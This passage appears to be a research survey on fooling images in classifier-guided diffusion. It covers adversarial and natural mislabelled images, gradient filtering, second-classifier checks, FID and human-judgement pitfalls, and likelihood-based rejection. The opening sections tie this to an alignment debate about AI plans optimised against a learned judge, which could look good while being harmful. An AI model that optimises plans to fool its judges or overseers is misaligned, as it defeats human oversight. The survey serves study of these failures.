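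The defender of Soares then pointed out that classifier guidance does apply optimisation pressure, but the prior limits it. Without the prior, the images are nightmarish. The prior helps by giving up some quality to keep the output typical. Little quality is lost with faces, because they are common in the training data, but more would be lost with a plan that had to be better than anything people had done before. The opponent conceded part of this, noting that when the judge guides diffusion-based planners more strongly, their plans score higher but become less realistic.

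Another commenter defended Grace by arguing that the analogy concerns only whether a learned model leaves out something important, and that the quality of generated faces suggests it need not. The analogy doesn't require classifiers that withstand a determined search for inputs that fool them, and alignment may not require such classifiers either.

### Claims that image experiments can test

Fooling images are good evidence for Soares's claim about maximising when the judge is an ordinary image classifier. The claim is less secure for learned judges in general, because maximising an adversarially trained classifier's score can produce recognisable features.

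Soares's opponents are right that conditional diffusion models draw convincing pictures without maximising a class score. The reply about guidance is also right, as the failed "indigo bird" picture and the missing fly show. Both can be right because a system that contains a good model of faces can also contain a face detector that a search can fool.

The defender of Soares also made a directly testable prediction that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then guided with a face classifier, would produce distorted faces or none at all. The nearest evidence is mixed, and none of it tests this directly. PPGN's ImageNet generator handled unfamiliar scene classes such as "alley" but failed on people and giraffes when a captioning network supplied the target.

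The tradeoff between quality and typicality depends on the target. MIRA made pictures much brighter while GPT-4o still chose them over the alternatives, but it raised Aesthetic Score only a little. Brightness is easy to measure and change, so the Aesthetic Score result is probably a better guide to harder targets.

Other parts of the dispute concern systems that image experiments don't include, so these experiments can't show whether a future AI will plan by sampling or by maximising, or whether an AI that understands human values will act on them. Mistakes may also be harder to spot in plans than in images. Anyone can see that the fly is missing, whereas a harmful plan might look good even to careful human judges. A defender of Soares argued that this would remain a problem even if perfect human labellers replaced the learned judge.

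*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* continues the wider disagreement, responding to a later book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It discusses the concern that training gives AIs strange drives that become dangerous in unfamiliar situations, and treats this concern as serious but less worrying than Yudkowsky does.

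## Telling a correct image from a fooled classifier

A classifier can be confidently wrong about a generated picture in two ways. The picture may be a fooling image that looks like nothing in particular, or it may be a natural-looking picture of the wrong thing. A generative prior penalizes static and scattered parts by assigning them a low probability p(x), but it doesn't rule out a plausible photograph of something else. It can even lead the search to one, since a search that can't use static must raise the classifier's confidence with natural-looking pictures.

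Classifiers also make this mistake on real photographs. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a school bus that ResNet-50 labels as a snowplough, apparently because it has learned to associate vehicles beside snowbanks with snowploughs.

### Natural pictures of the wrong thing

Collins and colleagues developed a method to produce such mistakes deliberately. Text prompts guide Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards one class, such as a tiger, while an ordinary classifier's gradient guides it towards a different target class, such as toilet paper. One of the prompts names both classes, which makes the diffusion model more likely to mix features of the target class into the picture. The method also averages the gradient over augmentations and uses time travel.

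When ResNet-50 guided image generation towards random target classes, it mislabelled 96.9 per cent of 2,000 images. People were rarely misled. Collins and colleagues showed 22 volunteers 60 random images made with ResNet-50 and asked whether each contained the class in the prompt, the target class or neither. The volunteers saw the class in the prompt in 91 per cent of cases and the target class in 7 per cent. Someone who relied on ResNet-50 to confirm the target class could therefore accept images of something else, such as tigers instead of toilet paper.

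Shen and colleagues use augmentations to suppress adversarial gradients, but images found with augmentations still misled classifiers. Without augmentations, 98.7 per cent of the images misled ResNet-50 and 48.5 per cent misled Inception-v3, which was not used in the search. With them, the figures were 96.9 and 60.1 per cent. Averaging over augmentations removes many of the faint patterns that work on only one classifier, so the search makes more use of visible features of the target class, which other classifiers also respond to.

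Collins and colleagues also varied the strength of the ResNet-50 guidance. The table gives their results, including those for ViT-H, a large vision transformer that did not guide the search.

| Guidance strength | ResNet-50 wrong (%) | ViT-H wrong (%) | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 32 | 233.5 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 62 | 36 | 242.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 86 | 36 | 266.5 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 96 | 46 | 319.0 | 4.7 |

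Each row uses only 50 images, far too few for a reliable FID, so only the trend means much. Raising the strength from 20 to 100 increased deception by 48 points and FID by 33. Raising it from 100 to 200 increased deception by only 10 points but FID by 52.5. Most of the deception therefore appeared before most of the loss of quality, so a user who waited for the images to look bad would have noticed the problem too late.

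### Filtering out adversarial gradients

In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) explain the decisions of document classifiers by generating counterfactual images, which show the smallest meaningful change that would make a classifier give a document a different label. They had to avoid the same problem, because in early experiments using the classifier's gradient directly mostly produced adversarial examples, as others had found with photographs.

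One remedy for fooling images, which comes from earlier work on photographs, compares two gradients. One comes from the classifier being explained. The other is the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the label, which classifier-free guidance also uses.

```
at each sampling step:
    c ← gradient of the classifier being explained
    d ← class gradient implied by the diffusion model
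    at each position in the compressed image:
        if the angle between c and d is more than 45°:
            set c to zero at that position
    take the guided step with what is left of c
```

As in classifier-free guidance, the diffusion model's gradient is less likely to point towards a faint pattern that only the classifier responds to. But some adversarial changes should still pass the filter by chance, because each position in the compressed image holds three numbers, and a random direction in three dimensions is within 45 degrees of a given one about 15 per cent of the time. The filter may also remove genuine evidence of what the classifier relies on if the diffusion model doesn't associate it with the class.

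In tests on 10,000 business documents, the method changed a ConvNeXt classifier's label in 98.6 per cent of cases, with a mean confidence of 99.8 per cent. A second stage restores every patch of the original document that the new label doesn't depend on. This lowered the mean confidence to 93.5 per cent and improved FID from 9.80 to 2.53. But Saifullah and colleagues measure FID between the changed documents and the originals, so restoring original patches improves the score whatever the new document looks like.

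These figures can't show how well the filter works, because the classifier being explained is also used to measure success. The examples are more informative. In one, changing only the header changed the classifier's label from letter to memo. This helps explain the classifier even if a person would still call the document a letter.

### Checking with a second classifier

The search is designed to raise the guiding classifier's confidence, so low confidence can reveal that the search failed, but high confidence doesn't show that the image is correct.

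A classifier that was not used in the search is a better check, but fooling images can fool other networks too, and so can natural pictures of the wrong thing. Collins and colleagues made images with ResNet-50 and random target classes. ViT-H mislabelled 36.8 per cent of them, and an adversarially trained ResNet mislabelled 55.3 per cent. The trained ResNet's resistance to small changes gave little protection, presumably because the images contain visible features of the target class.

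Those rates probably overstate how much of the deception transferred, because they include any wrong label. At the weakest guidance, ViT-H already mislabelled 32 per cent of the images, nearly as many as ResNet-50 did, so many of its errors may come from images that are hard to classify. Counting how often the second classifier gives the target label would measure transfer more directly.

The second classifier should differ from the first in architecture and, if possible, training data. Lee and Lee describe evaluation as circular when the guiding and scoring networks share weaknesses. Their survey of methods for guiding diffusion models without extra training found that FreeDoM used identical networks for guidance and scoring, and another method used the same face recogniser to guide the faces and to score them.

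### What Inception score and FID leave out

The Inception score does not take the requested class into account, so an image confidently classified as the wrong thing still counts towards a higher score. In the ResNet-50 test above, the score rose slightly while FID got much worse. The score did fall, from 3.9 to 2.9, when ViT-H guided the search at the highest strength, so it can detect some severe damage.

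FID is a better measure of naturalness but also ignores the requested label. When Collins and colleagues chose target classes similar to the class in the prompt, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.3 per cent of the images, yet their FID was 51.4, compared with 58.0 for a set of unaltered photographs (lower is better). The two sets may differ in size, which affects FID, but the score clearly did not reflect the classifier's errors.

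The choice of reference images matters as well. FID fits a Gaussian to the features of each set of images and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. With a single feature, the distance is

(m_1 − m_2)² + (s_1 − s_2)²

where m and s are the means and standard deviations. In the two-class example, with means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1 in each class, the data as a whole have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The table applies the formula to three sets of samples intended for the class with mean +1.

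| Samples | Distance from all data | Distance from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from both classes, ignoring the request | 0 | 1.17 |
| Drawn correctly from the target class | 1.17 | 0 |
| All at 2.45, where the class weight is 100 | 8.00 | 3.10 |

The sampler that did not condition on the target class scores best when samples are compared with all the data, but the correct sampler scores best when they are compared with the target class alone. The concentrated samples score badly in both comparisons, although the classifier is 99.3 per cent confident in them.

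### Reading a sweep over guidance strength

Lee and Lee apply this idea to photographs of birds. Their benchmark has 143 species, each belonging to one of 30 ImageNet bird classes. Classifier-free guidance steers the diffusion model towards the broad class, such as hummingbird, and the gradient of a bird classifier steers it towards one species, such as the ruby-throated hummingbird. They evaluate the images with a different bird classifier. At each guidance strength, they generate 64 images per species, or 9,152 in all, and calculate FID against all of ImageNet and target-class FID against about 90,000 photographs of 525 bird species, including the 143.

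The table gives some of their results for DiT, which predicts noise, and JiT, which predicts the clean image. Accuracy is the share of images that the judging classifier assigns to the intended species.

| Model | Guidance strength | Accuracy (%) | FID against ImageNet | Target-class FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.1 | 26.6 | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| DiT | 0.5 | 29.6 | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| JiT | 3 | 26.6 | 6.9 | 32.9 |
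| JiT | 8 | 26.0 | – | 30.6 |

When both models have an accuracy of about 26.6 per cent, they look equivalent on the usual measures, but their target-class FIDs differ by 5.2 points. Comparing them at equal accuracy makes sense because the same guidance strength has different effects in different models. Here, a strength of 3 in one corresponds to 0.1 in the other.

The next step is to track each model's FID as the guidance strength increases from zero. If FID against ImageNet rises while target-class FID falls, guidance is narrowing the output to the intended kind of picture. If both rise, the pictures are becoming unnatural. The target-class FID of PixelFlow, a velocity predictor, fell from 44.1 without guidance to 36.2 at a strength of 2, then rose to 47.7 under strong guidance. The best strength is near the lowest target-class FID, even if accuracy is still increasing there.

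DiT shows a less obvious failure. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 raised its accuracy by three points and more than doubled its FID against ImageNet, but hardly improved its target-class FID. Many of the resulting pictures repeat the same poses and dark backgrounds. Precision would not have revealed this repetition, since DiT had the highest precision of the models. It appeared in DiT's recall, which stayed around 0.49, while JiT's reached 0.59.

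Target-class FID also has weaknesses. Lee and Lee pool all 143 species because 64 images are too few for a reliable FID on one species, so the score would not change if a model swapped two species, drawing each when asked for the other. The reference photographs also include hundreds of species that nobody asked for. Target-class FID therefore measures whether the whole set resembles photographs of birds, and only the judging classifier checks individual species. JiT's score also kept improving at a strength of 8, although its images had visibly lost fine detail.

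Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods from 2022 to 2025 and found that 15 reported neither precision nor recall. They write that these 15 can miss fooling images, because an image that fools the classifier still raises classifier accuracy. But several of them restore damaged photographs and compare the results with known originals, so not all 15 depended on classifier accuracy. Four of the 17 varied guidance strength systematically, according to one of the survey's counts, and most of the papers calculated FID from only 1,000 to 2,048 images.

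### Asking people what they see

People are the final judges of whether a picture is recognisable, but their answer depends heavily on how they are asked. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether fooling images are unrecognisable, as they are commonly described. They ran eight experiments, most with 200 online volunteers each. In most of the experiments, people saw an image that had fooled a network and tried to guess the network's label from a list. Five experiments used fooling images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved, and three used adversarial examples.

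Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was often close to 90 per cent. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often, on average, people agreed with the network. The table gives both figures for the five experiments with fooling images.

| Task | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Agreement by chance (%) |
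|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Network's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |

The two measures differ so much because people who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, as did half of those with one match. Someone guessing at random has about a 26 per cent chance of two or more matches and a 37 per cent chance of exactly one, so about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half of the images.

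Overall agreement was still well above chance, so "unrecognisable" is too strong for some of these images. The chain-link fence, for example, looks like a fence. But for 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the list of labels that people chose from. For an image of a bright orange curve that AlexNet labels "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Over ten images, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5 per cent of the time when the alternatives were competing labels like these, and 49.8 per cent of the time when they were random. Chance is 25 per cent. People therefore seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely answers, which is much easier than recognising an object. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people had truly recognised most of the images, and compared the experience to seeing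 a dog in a cloud without believing that a dog is there.

A test of generated pictures should ask people to name what they see without giving them a list of classes, and let them answer that they can't tell. If a list is necessary, it should include classes with similar colours and shapes. Such tests are harder for specialised classes, since few people can name 143 species of bird. For this reason, Collins and colleagues limited their study to 148 easily recognised classes.

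### Rejecting images with low p(x)

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so an automatic test of naturalness would be useful. In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested discounting a classifier's confidence wherever an image's probability, p(x), is low. Other researchers had proposed similar tests since the 1990s. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues examined whether p(x) can be used this way in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

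"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports that Glow, a generative model that calculates p(x) exactly, assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to unseen images from CIFAR-10, the dataset of animals and vehicles it was trained on. The averages were 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN and 3.464 for CIFAR-10. This measure is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a more probable image. Over an image's 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A likelihood threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

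The whole range of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so outliers did not cause the result. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and Glow trained on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet images. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the data. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its log density, leaving out a constant, is −‖x‖²/2, which averages −1,536 for the model's own samples. Points drawn with half the standard deviation average −384, so the model assigns them a density about e^1152 times higher. Yet it practically never generates them, because they lie in a region near the centre with very little volume.

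The same example explains why a poor rejection test can still be a good prior for generating images. Sampling rarely reaches a region with high probability density but almost no volume, although a search that only maximises p(x) can end there.

It also suggests a better test, which is to reject an image if its likelihood is unusually low or high. In the Gaussian, nearly all samples have a log density within 120 of −1,536, so an image at −384 would be rejected. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) develops this idea for small batches of images. But a checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a log density of exactly −1,536 and would pass, although it is nothing like a random sample. Similarly, a Glow model trained on celebrity faces assigned CIFAR images likelihoods so typical of faces that no threshold could reject them without also rejecting faces.

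*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists many other proposals, including likelihood ratios and corrections for an image's complexity, and objects that they all reduce the model's information to one or a few numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. This seems to conflict with what Nalisnick and colleagues found, which was that stopping training early would not have prevented the problem with SVHN. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

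These experiments used ordinary images from other collections, so they don't show directly how a likelihood test would handle fooling images. It would probably reject dense static. A black canvas with a few coloured dots is more likely to pass, because density models tend to favour plain pictures. The test also has to use a different model from the one that guided the search, or it will only confirm that the search raised p(x). Even a test with a perfect p(x) would accept a sharp picture of a tiger when the requested image was toilet paper.
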